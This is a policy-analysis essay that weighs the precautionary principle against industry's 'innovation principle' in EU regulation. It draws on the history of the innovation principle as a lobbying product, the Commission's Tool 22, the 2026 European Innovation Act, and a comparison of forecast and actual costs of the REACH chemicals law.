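# Innovation against precaution: how industry arguments shaped the regulation of chemicals, genetically modified crops and drugs, and what this means for AI

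## The precautionary principle and the argument from innovation

The precautionary principle is the idea that serious possible harm can justify protective action before the harm is scientifically certain. It grew out of German air-pollution law in the 1970s, where it was called *Vorsorgeprinzip* (roughly, "foresight principle"). It now appears in most international environmental treaties and in the treaties of the European Union. Governments have applied it, by name or in substance, to chemicals, medicines and genetically modified crops.

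Companies facing such rules have often argued that the rules would keep useful new products from the public. This is an example of innovation framing, which presents a safety rule mainly as a threat to new products, growth or competitiveness. In 2013 European industry used this framing to propose the innovation principle, which would require EU lawmakers to assess every rule's effect on innovation. The same argument is now common in debates over AI laws.

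### Weaker and stronger forms

The precautionary principle has no generally accepted definition. *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) cites a count of 19 versions. The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It bars states from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A regulator may still decide to do nothing for other reasons, for instance because every available measure costs too much.

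A group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued the much stronger Wingspread Statement in 1998 after a meeting in Wisconsin. It drops the condition that the harm be serious or irreversible and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Some advocates went further. The president of Friends of the Earth told a US Senate subcommittee in 2002 that activities with an uncertain risk of significant damage should not proceed until science shows that the damage will not occur.

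Several positions lie between these poles. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Cass Sunstein (2003) borrows four versions of the principle from a fellow law professor, Richard Stewart. Under the weakest, uncertainty does not rule out regulation. Under the second, regulators add a margin of safety below the level at which anyone has found harm. Under the third, they require the best available technology unless the maker shows that there is no appreciable risk. Under the strongest, they prohibit the activity unless the maker shows the same.

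### Legal status in the European Union and the United States

In the EU the weak form is binding law. Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bases environmental policy on the precautionary principle without defining it, and the courts have supplied much of its meaning. In 2002 an EU court called it a general principle of Community law that requires authorities to act against potential risks to health, safety and the environment, and to put those interests above economic ones (Bourguignon, 2015, *The precautionary principle*). This goes further than the Rio Declaration because it can oblige a regulator to act.

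The strong form of the principle applies more narrowly. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) requires precautionary measures to be proportionate, non-discriminatory, consistent with earlier measures and based on an examination of the costs and benefits of both action and inaction. Regulators must also review them as the science develops. The Commission accepted that a measure may sometimes shift the burden of proof to the producer, but added that this "cannot be made a general rule". According to the EU's legal summary, EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, consumers must in most cases show that a product is dangerous; the exceptions are medicines, pesticides and food additives. Garnett and Parsons examined 15 laws and judicial decisions and found that legislators followed the Commission's conditions inconsistently, while judges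 kept closer to them.

The United States has never adopted a general precautionary principle. John Graham, then the White House official in charge of reviewing regulations, said in 2002 that his government supported precautionary approaches but considered a universal principle mythical, "like a unicorn". But Congress has written precaution into particular statutes. The Clean Air Act calls for air-quality standards with "an adequate margin of safety", and in 1980 a federal appeals court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could limit lead in the air without first showing a medical consensus on harm.

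Workplace law went the other way in the same year. The federal safety agency had tightened its limit on benzene, a carcinogen, under a policy that left industry to prove that some level of exposure was safe. In the lead opinion at the U.S. Supreme Court, Justice Stevens concluded that the agency had exceeded its power because it had not shown that a significant risk was more likely than not. Under a presidential order of May 2025, federal agencies are to rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions" only where the law requires it or where such assumptions are otherwise pertinent, as quoted in the law firm Bergeson & Campbell's *President Signs EO to Restore Gold Standard for Science*.

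Europe is not always more cautious than the United States. The United States requires extensive testing of new medicines before sale, which amounts to the strong form of the precautionary principle. Europe has been stricter about hormones in beef, but the United States has been stricter about mad cow disease in beef and donated blood. Garnett and Parsons cite a comparison of 100 risks in which neither side was consistently more precautionary.

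### Burden of proof, premarket review and the two errors

The burden of proof falls either on the maker, who must show that a product is safe, or on the regulator, who must show that it is dangerous. Who bears it matters most when there is little evidence. Under premarket review, a product must pass a regulator's check before it may be sold. This puts the burden on the maker, so gaps in the evidence keep the product off the market. Without such review, the same gaps allow the product to stay on sale until somebody shows that it does harm.

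The practical reason to put the burden of proof on the maker is that the maker can most easily produce the information. Leaded petrol shows what can happen when the burden falls on regulators instead. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* describes how the industry held a near-monopoly on research into leaded petrol from 1925 until the 1970s, which left public authorities dependent on evidence from the companies they were supposed to regulate. But how heavy the burden is depends on what the maker has to prove. Nobody can prove the absence of all risk, but a maker can often show that a risk is small or that the benefits justify it.

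A regulator working with incomplete evidence can allow a harmful product (a false negative) or block or restrict a good one (a false positive). Given the same evidence, demanding more proof of safety makes false negatives less likely and false positives more likely. The economist Talbot Page argued that when the possible harm is catastrophic and the forgone benefit modest, a false negative is much worse than a false positive. In discussing Page's work, the National Academies endorse the aim of balancing the harms from both errors, but note that cautious assumptions protect people only if caution does not mean giving up large benefits and if removing one hazard does not create another.

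Each side also thinks that the harm from its opponents' error is the one people overlook. The preface to the first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) describes the costs of prevention as tangible, clearly allocated and often short term, and the costs of failing to act as diffuse and late. Sunstein replies that people feel losses more keenly than forgone gains, and so overlook the patient who would have recovered on a drug that never reached the market. Both observations are sound, because it is hard to trace either mesothelioma decades after exposure to asbestos or a death for lack of a medicine to a regulator's decision.

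### The argument from innovation in five premises

The argument from innovation concludes that lawmakers should drop, delay or narrow a rule because of the innovation it would cost. Stated in full, it needs five premises:

1. The rule will cost about what industry says.
2. A weaker rule leaves new products freer.
3. The cost will mean fewer useful new products.
4. The products lost are worth more than the harm prevented.
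5. No other rule would protect as well at a smaller loss.

The first is a forecast, which researchers can check by comparing ex ante estimates, made before a rule applies, with ex post measurements, made afterwards. Companies know their own costs better than regulators do, but they have a reason to quote a high figure and may not yet know what cheaper methods they will find once the rule applies.

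The second premise doesn't always hold, because a law can be lenient overall and still be hard on new products. This happens through grandfathering, when lawmakers exempt products already on the market from testing requirements that new ones must meet.

The third premise needs its own evidence, because even an expensive rule may not reduce the number of useful products. A firm can absorb the expense or move its research towards safer substitutes, and restricting an old product can make room for a new one. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner give the example of saccharin, whose presence on the market had deterred companies from developing more costly low-calorie sweeteners.

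The fourth premise is a comparison of the two errors, so it requires a common measure, such as lives or money. This premise is the hardest to test because the products in question do not exist.

In the late 1970s, US regulators considered banning nitrites in bacon because these preservatives can form carcinogens in the body. A ban would have raised the risk of botulism, which nitrites prevent. Instead, in 1978 the Department of Agriculture ordered producers to use less nitrite and to combine it with vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the reaction that forms the carcinogens. Hansen and Tickner report that within a year of the start of a monitoring programme, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of the carcinogens. The risk of botulism was therefore a good argument against a ban, but a poor one against regulating nitrites at all.

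Some premises matter more to the argument than others. If a rule costs half of what industry forecast, the argument may still hold in a weaker form. If the fifth premise fails, regulators should replace the rule rather than drop it, because dropping it would remove protection without any benefit.

### The case against strong precaution

Sunstein provides the best general support for taking lost innovation seriously. He criticizes the strong form of the precautionary principle, which he takes to require regulation whenever there is a scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He objects that the principle gives no guidance, rather than that it leads to bad policy. Regulation carries risks too, so a principle that forbids every risky step forbids regulating, not regulating and everything in between.

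He identifies two ways regulation creates risk. First, it can take away what he calls opportunity benefits. Strict testing protects patients from bad drugs, but it also produces the drug lag, the delay before a medicine available in one country is approved in another with stricter review. He asks whether it is precautionary to require the tests or to waive them. Second, regulation can produce substitute risks. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Limits on arsenic in tap water can make small water companies too expensive to run, and their customers may then dig private wells. The head of the EPA said in 2001 that this had happened in places where natural arsenic was far above the legal limit.

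Sunstein argues that the strong principle gives no guidance, and that so many people find it useful for psychological reasons. People fear losses more than they value gains, trust nature too much, dwell on dangers that come easily to mind, and neglect both probabilities and side effects. The principle seems to guide them only because they overlook some of the consequences.

The objection is good, but it proves less than industry's use of it suggests. Sunstein calls the weak versions of the principle "unobjectionable and important", useful against private groups that demand unambiguous proof of harm, and he finds the Commission's 2000 guidelines generally sensible because they call for comparing action with inaction. The objection also does not show that any particular premarket review is a mistake. A law that demands proof of safety for one class of products does not cause paralysis. It accepts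 a greater risk of keeping safe products off the market in order to keep harmful ones out, and anyone defending that choice has to compare the consequences of the two errors. The fourth premise concerns this comparison, which may support premarket review or count against it.

### The case for acting early

The argument for precaution is mostly historical. *Late lessons from early warnings*, published by the European Environment Agency in two volumes in 2001 and 2013, collects 34 case studies of hazards and how governments responded. Doctors reported injuries from radiation in 1896, and a credible warning about asbestos followed in 1898. Public health scientists warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, half a century before most governments acted. A credible warning about the gases that damage the ozone layer came in 1974. Only five of the 34 cases describe precautionary action, among them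 France's early ban on a toxic paint for ships' hulls. The Agency estimates that delays led to millions of deaths worldwide and very large economic losses.

Its explanation is partly scientific, since causes are hard to establish in complex systems, and partly commercial. In almost all the cases reviewed, companies thought it profitable to continue with the suspect product because other people bore most of the damage. If so, that is a reason to discount a company's own estimate of what a rule would cost society.

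These histories show that false negatives can do enormous harm and last for decades, but not how common they are, because the editors mostly chose hazards that everyone now recognises. A regulator in 1898 could not have known which warnings would prove right. Judging whether acting on early warnings is good policy would also require counting the warnings that came to nothing. The European Environment Agency acknowledged this gap in its 2001 volume. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but no suitable ones emerged.

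### How many alarms were false

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) collected 88 alleged false positives by searching the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They counted a case as genuine only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. For that evidence they turned first to international scientific panels, then to national bodies and then to journals. Two of the three updated the work for the Agency's 2013 volume.

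Four of the 88 passed.

| Category | Cases | Reason for the classification | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 32 | Evidence uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | Evidence of hazard and exposure | Acid rain |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | Regulators never acted | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Risk defined too narrowly | 7 | Critics ignored another hazard | Nuclear power |
| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk could raise another | Nitrites in meat |
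| False positive | 4 | High confidence of no such risk | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" and that fear of them should not prevent warranted precaution. Their count is useful, but it does not support so broad a claim. A handful of books by critics of regulation supplied most of the cases, and the list includes accusations as weak as those about the ozone hole and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. Including such accusations lowers the share of confirmed false alarms. The 88 cases are a sample of complaints about precaution, so four in 88 is the rate at which these critics were demonstrably right, not the error rate of precautionary rules.

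The classification leans the same way. Regulators may act on slight evidence of harm, but the study counts a case as a false positive only on strong evidence of safety, so the 32 undecided cases all count against the critics for now. The study doesn't count the six trade-offs as false positives either, although they are the kind of case that worries Sunstein. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also disputes the "real risk" label, arguing that the study treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and disputed statistical associations as established causes. Cox argues that such criteria can classify even a nonexistent risk as real. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but maintain that genuine false positives in the literature are few.

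The four confirmed cases also have little to do with blocked innovation. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn against a blight that did much less damage than expected. In 1976 the government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and suspended the campaign after reports linked the vaccine to a rare neurological disease. Saccharin got a warning label, but it was an old product.

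Only food irradiation resembles the loss that industry warns about. The US Food and Drug Administration withdrew its permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968, after studies found harm in animals. It approved no further uses until the 1980s, by which time a World Health Organization review had found the technology safe. Even here the size of the loss is uncertain, because shoppers were reluctant to buy irradiated food after regulators allowed it. Products that companies abandon at the planning stage because the tests would cost too much are even harder to count, since they cause no public scare and a search for such scares would miss them.

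## The innovation principle in European Union lawmaking

The European Risk Forum, an industry-financed think tank in Brussels, launched the innovation principle in 2013. Within four years, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had added a version of the principle to its own rulebook.

### From a tobacco campaign to the Commission's rulebook

The Forum began as part of a campaign by the cigarette maker British American Tobacco. *Working the System*, a study of the company's internal documents, describes how the company tried in the 1990s to make risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis legally binding in EU policymaking. It approached the European Policy Centre, a leading think tank, which formed a risk forum on behalf of the company and its allies. *Why meta-regulation matters for public health* (Lauber and Brooks, 2023) describes this lobbying as "one level up", because it targets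 the procedure for making all rules instead of a single proposal. The company's documents show that it expected such procedures to help it defeat restrictions on smoking.

Because the forum excluded non-governmental organisations, the Centre asked it to leave in 2007, and it became independent. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates business lobbying, the forum's members have included British American Tobacco, Philip Morris, the oil company Chevron, the chemical companies Dow, BASF and Bayer, and trade associations for chemicals, plastics and fuels. The tobacco companies disappeared from the forum's published member list in September 2018, just after the campaign group asked the Commission for documents. The forum's chair replied that they had left voluntarily and had taken no part in promoting the innovation principle. However, British American Tobacco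 is listed as a participant in at least one meeting on the principle with the Commission's research department in 2017.

The documents that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained show how the principle advanced. In October 2013 twelve chief executives wrote to the presidents of the three main EU institutions to complain that recent regulatory policy was harming innovation. In November 2014, 22 signatories of a second letter asked the new Commission president, Jean-Claude Juncker, to make the innovation principle an overarching priority. In June 2015 the Forum and two general business associations, BusinessEurope and the European Roundtable of Industrialists, published a joint paper asking the EU to test every initiative against an "innovation checklist". The research commissioner endorsed the idea in a speech the same day. A few months later his department included the principle in a working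 document and cited only the joint paper as its source.

In January 2016 the Netherlands took over the presidency of the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, and worked closely with the business groups. In April it became clear that other governments hardly knew the principle, so the groups held a breakfast meeting to explain it to their officials. In May the ministers adopted conclusions that called for taking the effect on research and innovation into account in EU policy. Governments had disagreed about whether to add that this did not weaken precaution, and settled on a footnote in which "the Council recalls the Precautionary Principle". Dutch officials said that putting precaution next to the innovation principle in the main text would have devalued it. Geert van Calster, a law professor at Leuven, thought industry's strategy was to get the innovation principle into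 as many documents as possible, so that people would come to believe it really was a principle.

The next dispute was over Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, with a working budget of €100 billion. The draft law mentioned the innovation principle twice, the first time it had appeared in a legal text before the European Parliament. Before a vote in December 2018, Corporate Europe Observatory urged members to reject it, arguing that it would steer more public research money to industry. A reference in a funding programme adds to the pile of documents that van Calster described, but it does not oblige anyone to apply the principle to a law on pesticides. The principle still has no legal basis of its own, according to *Assessment of the State of Play of the Innovation Principle*, a study for the Commission by Renda, Dell’Aquila and colleagues (2026).

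### What Tool 22 asks of officials

Before proposing a major law, the Commission normally publishes an impact assessment, which compares the policy options and their likely effects. An internal quality-control body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, reviews it. In 2017 the Commission added the innovation principle to its guidance for this work, the Better Regulation Toolbox, as Tool 21 (now Tool 22).

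Officials following Tool 22 first consider whether a planned law could affect innovation and whether emerging technologies could make the law obsolete. If innovation is relevant, they consult companies and researchers, then compare the options by asking which barriers each would create, whether it would deter investment in research, how it would affect small and large firms, and whether it would lock in today's technology. They can use figures such as research spending and patents, but according to the tool, many effects are hard to quantify.

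The tool also covers how to write the law. Officials can add a sunset clause, which makes a law expire unless lawmakers renew it, or prescribe a result and leave the method open. They can also provide for a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test new products for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. Once the law applies, an evaluation should cover whether it has hindered innovation.

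The tool therefore addresses two premises of the argument from innovation: that a rule will mean fewer useful new products, and that no other rule would protect as well while losing fewer of them. It is less help in weighing the lost products against the harm prevented. Renda and colleagues found no official guidance on how to balance the innovation principle against precaution.

The Commission's version is also narrower than the Forum's. The European Commission's *Ensuring EU legislation supports innovation* ties the principle to upholding Europe's "rigorous standards to meet societal needs", and the research department's definition favours innovations that serve the EU's environmental, social and economic objectives. Legal scholars at Leuven had criticised the Forum's version for considering only jobs, growth and competitiveness. The Commission also warns officials about bias in consultations,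 for example when no new companies respond. This is a real danger, because officials can hear from established firms but not from firms that a rule might prevent from ever starting.

### How it differs from the precautionary principle

| | Precautionary principle | Innovation principle |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | EU treaty and court rulings | Commission guidance, which is optional |
| Trigger | Possible serious harm that is still uncertain | A planned law that may affect innovation |
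| Burden of proof | Can shift to the maker | No legal burden on anyone; officials are to examine the effect |
| Result | Can justify or even require protection | An analysis that dictates no decision |

In June 2016 the Commission's in-house think tank argued that the treaties' references to innovation and technological progress could amount to an "implicit Treaty-based innovation principle". This would have put innovation on a more equal footing with precaution. Lauber and Brooks note that there is currently no legal ground for dismissing a law because officials did not follow the Better Regulation guidance.

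The two principles are compatible as long as the innovation principle only requires regulators to gather information. A regulator can restrict a suspect chemical on incomplete evidence and still estimate which products will be lost as a result. The principles conflict when regulators treat lost innovation as a reason to wait for firm proof of harm.

Some supporters want this change. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that promotes technology and productivity, asks the EU to replace precaution with the innovation principle as the guide to digital regulation and to write that principle into the treaty. ITIF's *Comments to the European Commission Regarding the European Innovation Act* (2025) also recommends basing measures against risk on "concrete evidence of harm". That would place the burden of proof on regulators, which Tool 22 does not do.

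### How often the Commission assesses innovation

Andrea Renda and colleagues used AI to help examine all 219 impact assessments that the Commission published from 2020 to 2025. Renda, the lead author, had earlier written in favour of innovation-friendly regulation and co-written a 2019 evaluation of the innovation principle, so the study's criticism does not come from an opponent of the principle.

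The study rates 65–70% of the assessments as moderately or highly relevant to innovation. Only 40 of the 219 (18%) explicitly assessed effects on research and innovation, and most of those did not quantify them. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board had reported a share of 35% for 2017 and 2018. One assessment, for the EU's AI Act, cited the tool, and two others named the innovation principle. The Board found shortcomings related to innovation in 54 cases but did not invoke the principle in any of them.

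Excluding assessments with little relevance to innovation raises the 18% to a little over a quarter. Renda and colleagues also report a count by the European Parliament's research service, which found that 24 of 143 assessments from 2019 to 2024 examined the effects on economic innovation and another 33 did so partially, for a total of 40%. On each count, most assessments did not examine innovation.

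This is partly because officials now approach innovation through competitiveness. In 2023 the Commission introduced a separate competitiveness check, which includes the capacity to innovate. Of the 80 assessments that followed, 59 considered competitiveness in some form, but only 13 assessments in the sample included research or innovation indicators in that analysis. The check is a poor substitute for assessing innovation itself, because a firm can become more competitive when its costs fall, without developing anything new.

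These figures suggest that the principle has little influence as a procedure. Renda and colleagues call it mainly a "narrative framing device" and "moderately helpful, but not transformative". They found no case in which concern for innovation had unequivocally determined the content of a law, although the AI Act came closest. Officials often cite innovation in support of their own proposals, arguing that clear and uniform rules will encourage it. The Board has repeatedly asked them for evidence of this. Industry had wanted lawmakers to count the innovation that a rule would prevent, but in many cases they have assumed that the rule would increase innovation.

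Laws can also promote new technology without Tool 22. When the Commission proposed stricter emissions trading for airlines, its impact assessment compared the options by their environmental and economic effects and did not use the tool. The resulting law still encourages innovation, mainly by reserving 20 million emission allowances to narrow the price gap between sustainable and conventional aviation fuel.

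Counting references also cannot show whether officials dropped or softened a proposal before they assessed it, which is the stage where critics expect the principle to do the most damage. It cannot show that the laws without an assessment deprived Europe of any useful products either. Missing assessments also affect deregulation, because the Commission has skipped full impact assessments for several urgent measures, including packages meant to simplify existing law.

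### A lobbying device or a missing safeguard

Critics object first to calling it a principle. Oscar Alarik, a lawyer at a Swedish conservation society, told Corporate Europe Observatory that principles of EU law normally develop through international declarations, scholarship and court rulings, whereas the innovation principle is "simply a lobby product". European trade unions warned that companies could use it as a "torpedo" to sink regulation before any democratic debate. Corporate Europe Observatory adds that a company can easily allege harm to innovation when "innovation" is undefined.

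The documents show that the principle's promoters had particular laws in mind. In March 2015 the Forum told the Commission's research department that REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, stigmatised certain products and that laws of this kind should trigger the principle. At a Forum meeting in 2017, pesticide lobbyists complained about the blacklisting of substances that were innovative, judging by the number of patents, or "indispensable/useful". Including "indispensable/useful" substances would extend the principle to any existing product that its maker considers valuable. The argument for innovation does not justify this, because keeping an existing product on sale creates nothing new.

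Business also has more opportunities to press its case. Lauber and Brooks found that between 2015 and 2022 no outside organisation had more disclosed meetings about Better Regulation with senior Commission officials and the Board than BusinessEurope. Companies can also supply the evidence. When the Commission proposed new packaging rules, McDonald's campaigned against their focus on reuse. It used a consultancy report, which it presented as an impact assessment, concluding that reuse could raise costs and increase plastic waste.

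But Lauber and Brooks accept that corporate support does not in itself make the Better Regulation agenda harmful. Industry's authorship is a good reason to examine the principle closely, but it does not show that asking about innovation is wrong. Renda and colleagues give academics more of the credit. In their account, the Commission drew on research showing that strict, well-designed rules can stimulate innovation, and produced guidance on designing rules better instead of the deregulation that industry wanted. Both accounts are partly right. Tool 22 shares much of the business groups' checklist, including its emphasis on compliance costs, flexible rules and sunset clauses, but the Commission attached these to public objectives that the Forum's version had left out.

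Defenders of the principle argue that lawmakers would otherwise overlook lost innovation. ITIF argues that reviewers concentrate on immediate costs and miss slower effects on innovation, and that existing assessments are inconsistent and often poor. It proposes an Office of Innovation Review within the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, with authority to push EU bodies towards the least harmful way of reaching their goals. The 2026 figures support this diagnosis, since they show that officials often do not examine innovation even where it is relevant. They also count against the unions' prediction so far, because officials almost never cite the tool and it is therefore unlikely to have blocked many proposals.

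ITIF's remedy is less even-handed. It wants the Board to stop requiring an assessment of employment effects for rules that would clearly advance digital innovation, because it says the requirement penalises rules that raise productivity. Failing that, it wants expected productivity and wage gains counted alongside any effect on jobs. The second proposal is reasonable, but the first would hide possible job losses from lawmakers, and the best reason for having an innovation principle is to show them harms they would otherwise miss.

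### The European Innovation Act

A stronger procedure seemed likely in 2026. In May, a European Commission page on the planned European Innovation Act still described an "innovation stress test" for laws being prepared or revised. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body, had also proposed a stress test for new legislation, according to its *A new push for Europe’s innovation and start up landscape*.

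Table.Media's *European Innovation Act* (2026) reported in March that negative opinions from the Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board were delaying the Act. *The European Innovation Act, tested* (Schrepel, 2026) reports that the Board issued two negative opinions on the impact assessment, and that the Commission then removed the definitions of innovative startups, scaleups and enterprises.

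The Commission finally proposed the Act on 9 September 2026 and appears to have dropped the stress test. Schrepel analysed all 41 articles and finds two working parts: 28 articles on how public bodies buy research and development, and six on the valuation and licensing of patents. The Commission's announcement, available in Europalov's *Forordning om europeisk innovasjon*, does not mention a stress test either. It includes a separate proposal for a Council recommendation on regulatory sandboxes, but EU recommendations are not binding.

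The Act defines innovation, which Schrepel says no EU digital law had done in 25 years. The definition comes from public procurement law, with changes that let a merely improved marketing method count as innovation. This definition would help little in deciding whether a safety rule deprives society of anything valuable.

The proposal also gives less weight to caution as an obstacle than industry did in 2013. The Commission forecasts that the patent measures will unlock €10.2 billion a year in additional financing and that the procurement measures will add almost €26 billion a year to company profits. *EU Innovation Act*, Wolf's comment for the Centre for European Policy, traces Europe's weakness to several causes, including scarce venture capital, poor access to testing facilities and differences between national rules. Public purchasing, which makes up about 14% of EU economic output, could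 directly create demand for new products. ITIF had objected in 2025 that the plans left the precautionary principle unchallenged, and neither of the proposal's two main parts challenges it. The Parliament and the Council must still agree on the Act and could restore the stress test during their negotiations.

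## Forecast and actual costs of the European chemicals law REACH

The first premise of the argument from innovation is that a rule will cost about what industry says. The EU's main chemicals law, REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), is a good test of this premise because industry groups, governments and academics forecast its costs before the EU adopted it in 2006, and the last deadline for registering chemicals already on the market passed in 2018.

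### How REACH works

Earlier EU law, like its American counterpart, treated new and older chemicals differently. It set strict requirements for new chemicals and much looser ones for those first marketed before 1981, which made up most of the market. The European Commission's *Extended Impact Assessment* (2003) argued that this left too little information about older chemicals and put too much of the burden of proof on public authorities.

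REACH puts old and new chemicals under the same rules. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply data on its hazards. Larger volumes require more data. The company may not sell the substance without a registration, a rule often summed up as "no data, no market". Companies that make the same substance share data and split the cost. In the evaluation stage, the Agency checks the files and national authorities investigate substances that may pose a risk.

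Authorisation applies to substances of very high concern, such as those that cause cancer. The Agency first puts them on a public Candidate List. If the Commission then moves a substance to the authorisation list, companies may use it after a set date only with a time-limited permit, and they must show that the use is acceptable. To limit or ban a substance through restriction, the authorities must still show an unacceptable risk. REACH therefore places the burden of proof on companies for registration and authorisation but leaves it on regulators for restrictions.

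### Changes before adoption

The Commission set out its plan in a White Paper in February 2001, put a draft law online for consultation in 2003 and made its formal proposal in October of that year. In a memo, the European Commission (2003) estimated the proposal's direct costs to the chemical industry at €2.3 billion over 11 years, over €10 billion less than the draft's. By these estimates, the draft would have cost more than €12 billion, and the revisions cut that by over four-fifths.

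The Commission exempted polymers, the large molecules that make up plastics, until it could find a practical way to select those worth registering. It reduced the data required for substances made in quantities of 1 to 10 tonnes, the band with the most substances. It also replaced planned safety reports for customers with the data sheets that suppliers already used. Part of the saving depended on the Commission's assumption that regulators would accept computer models that predict toxicity from a molecule's structure, which would make many tests unnecessary.

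*Cry Wolf*, a report on industry cost forecasts by the Swedish environmental group ChemSec (2004, revised 2015), adds that the final law dropped a general duty of care and was less transparent. It describes a huge lobbying campaign centred on Cefic, the European chemical industry's association. The US government helped, with Secretary of State Colin Powell sending cables that urged American embassies in Europe to act on the industry's behalf.

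Some of these changes did little to reduce safety. Using existing data sheets mostly removed paperwork, but exempting polymers left a large class of materials unexamined. Still, industry was right that the early draft was expensive, and the Commission effectively conceded this by revising it.

### The competing forecasts

The Federation of German Industries hired the consultancy Arthur D. Little to forecast the effects of REACH on Germany. The French chemical industry association and the French government hired Mercer Management to forecast the effects on France. Both consultancies repeated their forecasts as the text of the law changed, and ChemSec reports the results for each version.

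| Forecast | Version assessed | Area and period | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur D. Little | 2001 White Paper | Germany | Up to 2.35 million jobs and 6.4% of economic output lost |
| Arthur D. Little | 2003 consultation draft | Germany | 1.74 million jobs and 4.7% of output lost |
| Mercer | 2001 White Paper | France, 10 years | €29–54 billion and up to 670,000 jobs lost |
| Mercer | Final proposal | France, 10 years | €28 billion and 360,000 jobs lost |
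| Cefic | Early estimate | European industry | €20–30 billion |
| Commission, direct costs | Final proposal | EU, 11 years | €2.3 billion |
| Commission, including customers | Final proposal | EU, 11–15 years | €2.8–5.2 billion |

The Commission started from the cost of testing and registering each substance. Fraunhofer ISI and Ökopol's *Analysis of the costs and benefits of the new EU chemicals policy* (2004), a study for the German environment agency, used nearly the same figures. It put the average cost at about €13,000 for a substance made in quantities of 1 to 10 tonnes a year and €252,000 for one above 1,000 tonnes. The Commission then used an economic model to estimate how producers and their customers would react, and predicted that only 1–2% of substances would disappear from the market. The range of €2.8–5.2 billion reflects different possible costs of replacing them.

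Arthur D. Little and Mercer expected far more substances to disappear. They predicted that manufacturers without a substitute would lose production and that the losses would spread along the supply chain. Their forecasts of job losses depend almost entirely on this spread. The entire EU chemical industry employed about 1.2 million people in 2000, and Arthur D. Little's worst case was a loss of nearly twice that many jobs in Germany alone.

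There is a good economic argument against such a chain reaction. Users will pay a higher price to keep a substance if it is worth more to them than the tests cost, and will switch to something else if it is not, so they should lose no more than the cost of the tests. The European Commission accepted that this does not always happen, for instance when a small producer can't afford the tests or doesn't know how badly its customers need the substance. Such cases are more likely when supply chains are long and secretive. But they would have to be very common for costs to reach several per cent of national output.

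Also, when one company withdraws a substance, its customers may still be able to buy it from another. Fraunhofer ISI and Ökopol interviewed 24 companies, including a maker of surfactants, the active ingredients in detergents. The surfactant maker expected not to register 40% of its substances, but thought that only 5–10% of those would disappear from the market. Other firms would continue to make the rest, though with less competition.

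Other forecasts were closer to the Commission's. According to the environmental news site edie, researchers at Tufts University in the US estimated direct costs of €3.5 billion over 11 years and indirect costs one and a half times as high. A British minister put direct costs across the EU at about £2.4 billion, then roughly €3.5 billion, in a written answer to Parliament (Hansard, 2004).

### What registration cost

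ChemSec's *Industry predicted the costs of REACH* (2019) puts the total cost of registration at €3 billion. For that money, companies submitted 90,637 registrations covering 21,601 substances. The EU chemical industry's sales from 2006 to 2017 came to €6,234 billion, so registration cost:

€3 billion ÷ €6,234 billion = 0.048% of sales

The total is 30% above the Commission's forecast and about an eighth of the midpoint of Cefic's range.

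*Monitoring the Impacts of REACH on Innovation, Competitiveness and SMEs* (2015), a study for the European Commission, supports the general size of this figure. It estimated that companies spent €459 million registering 2,998 substances at the 2013 deadline, which was within the forecast range. That is about €153,000 per substance, slightly less than the cheapest scenario in the German study for the volumes due for registration that year.

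The same study's estimates for the 2018 deadline were less certain. It estimated that companies would pay €228 million to register substances in the 1–10 tonne band, less than the €295 million the Commission had forecast. For the 10–100 tonne band, the cost could reach €1,136 million instead of the forecast €581 million if regulators did not accept computer models and similar methods in time. The Commission's forecast for this band relied on a technical advance that had not yet happened.

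### Comparing like with like

Comparing Cefic's forecast with the €3 billion is unfair to Cefic. ChemSec describes Cefic's €20–30 billion as the total cost of REACH to industry, but the €3 billion covers only registration, which ChemSec considers the main expense. It omits the cost of authorisation, of replacing withdrawn substances and of higher prices for customers. Cefic also made its forecast early. If the forecast referred to something like the consultation draft, the Commission's own estimate for that draft is a better benchmark, and Cefic's figure was about twice as high rather than eight times.

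The Commission's €2.3 billion is also not exactly comparable with the €3 billion, because the Commission lowered its total by discounting future costs to their present value and deducting expected savings on new chemicals.

A broader official study found a much heavier burden. The European Commission's *Chemicals industry* summarises an assessment of 70 EU laws that affected chemical companies between 2004 and 2014. Their direct costs came to about 2% of turnover in the subsectors studied, and chemicals legislation, including REACH, accounted for 30% of this:

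2% × 30% = 0.6% of turnover

The 0.6% is more than 12 times the 0.048% for registration. Applied to the same €6,234 billion of sales, it would be about €37 billion, more than Cefic forecast. This does not prove Cefic right, because the 0.6% includes the cost of other chemicals laws, such as the one on classification and labelling. Companies would also have had to pay some of these costs without REACH, and the period began before REACH existed. But the gap is too large for the cost of registration to be used as an estimate of the cost of the whole law.

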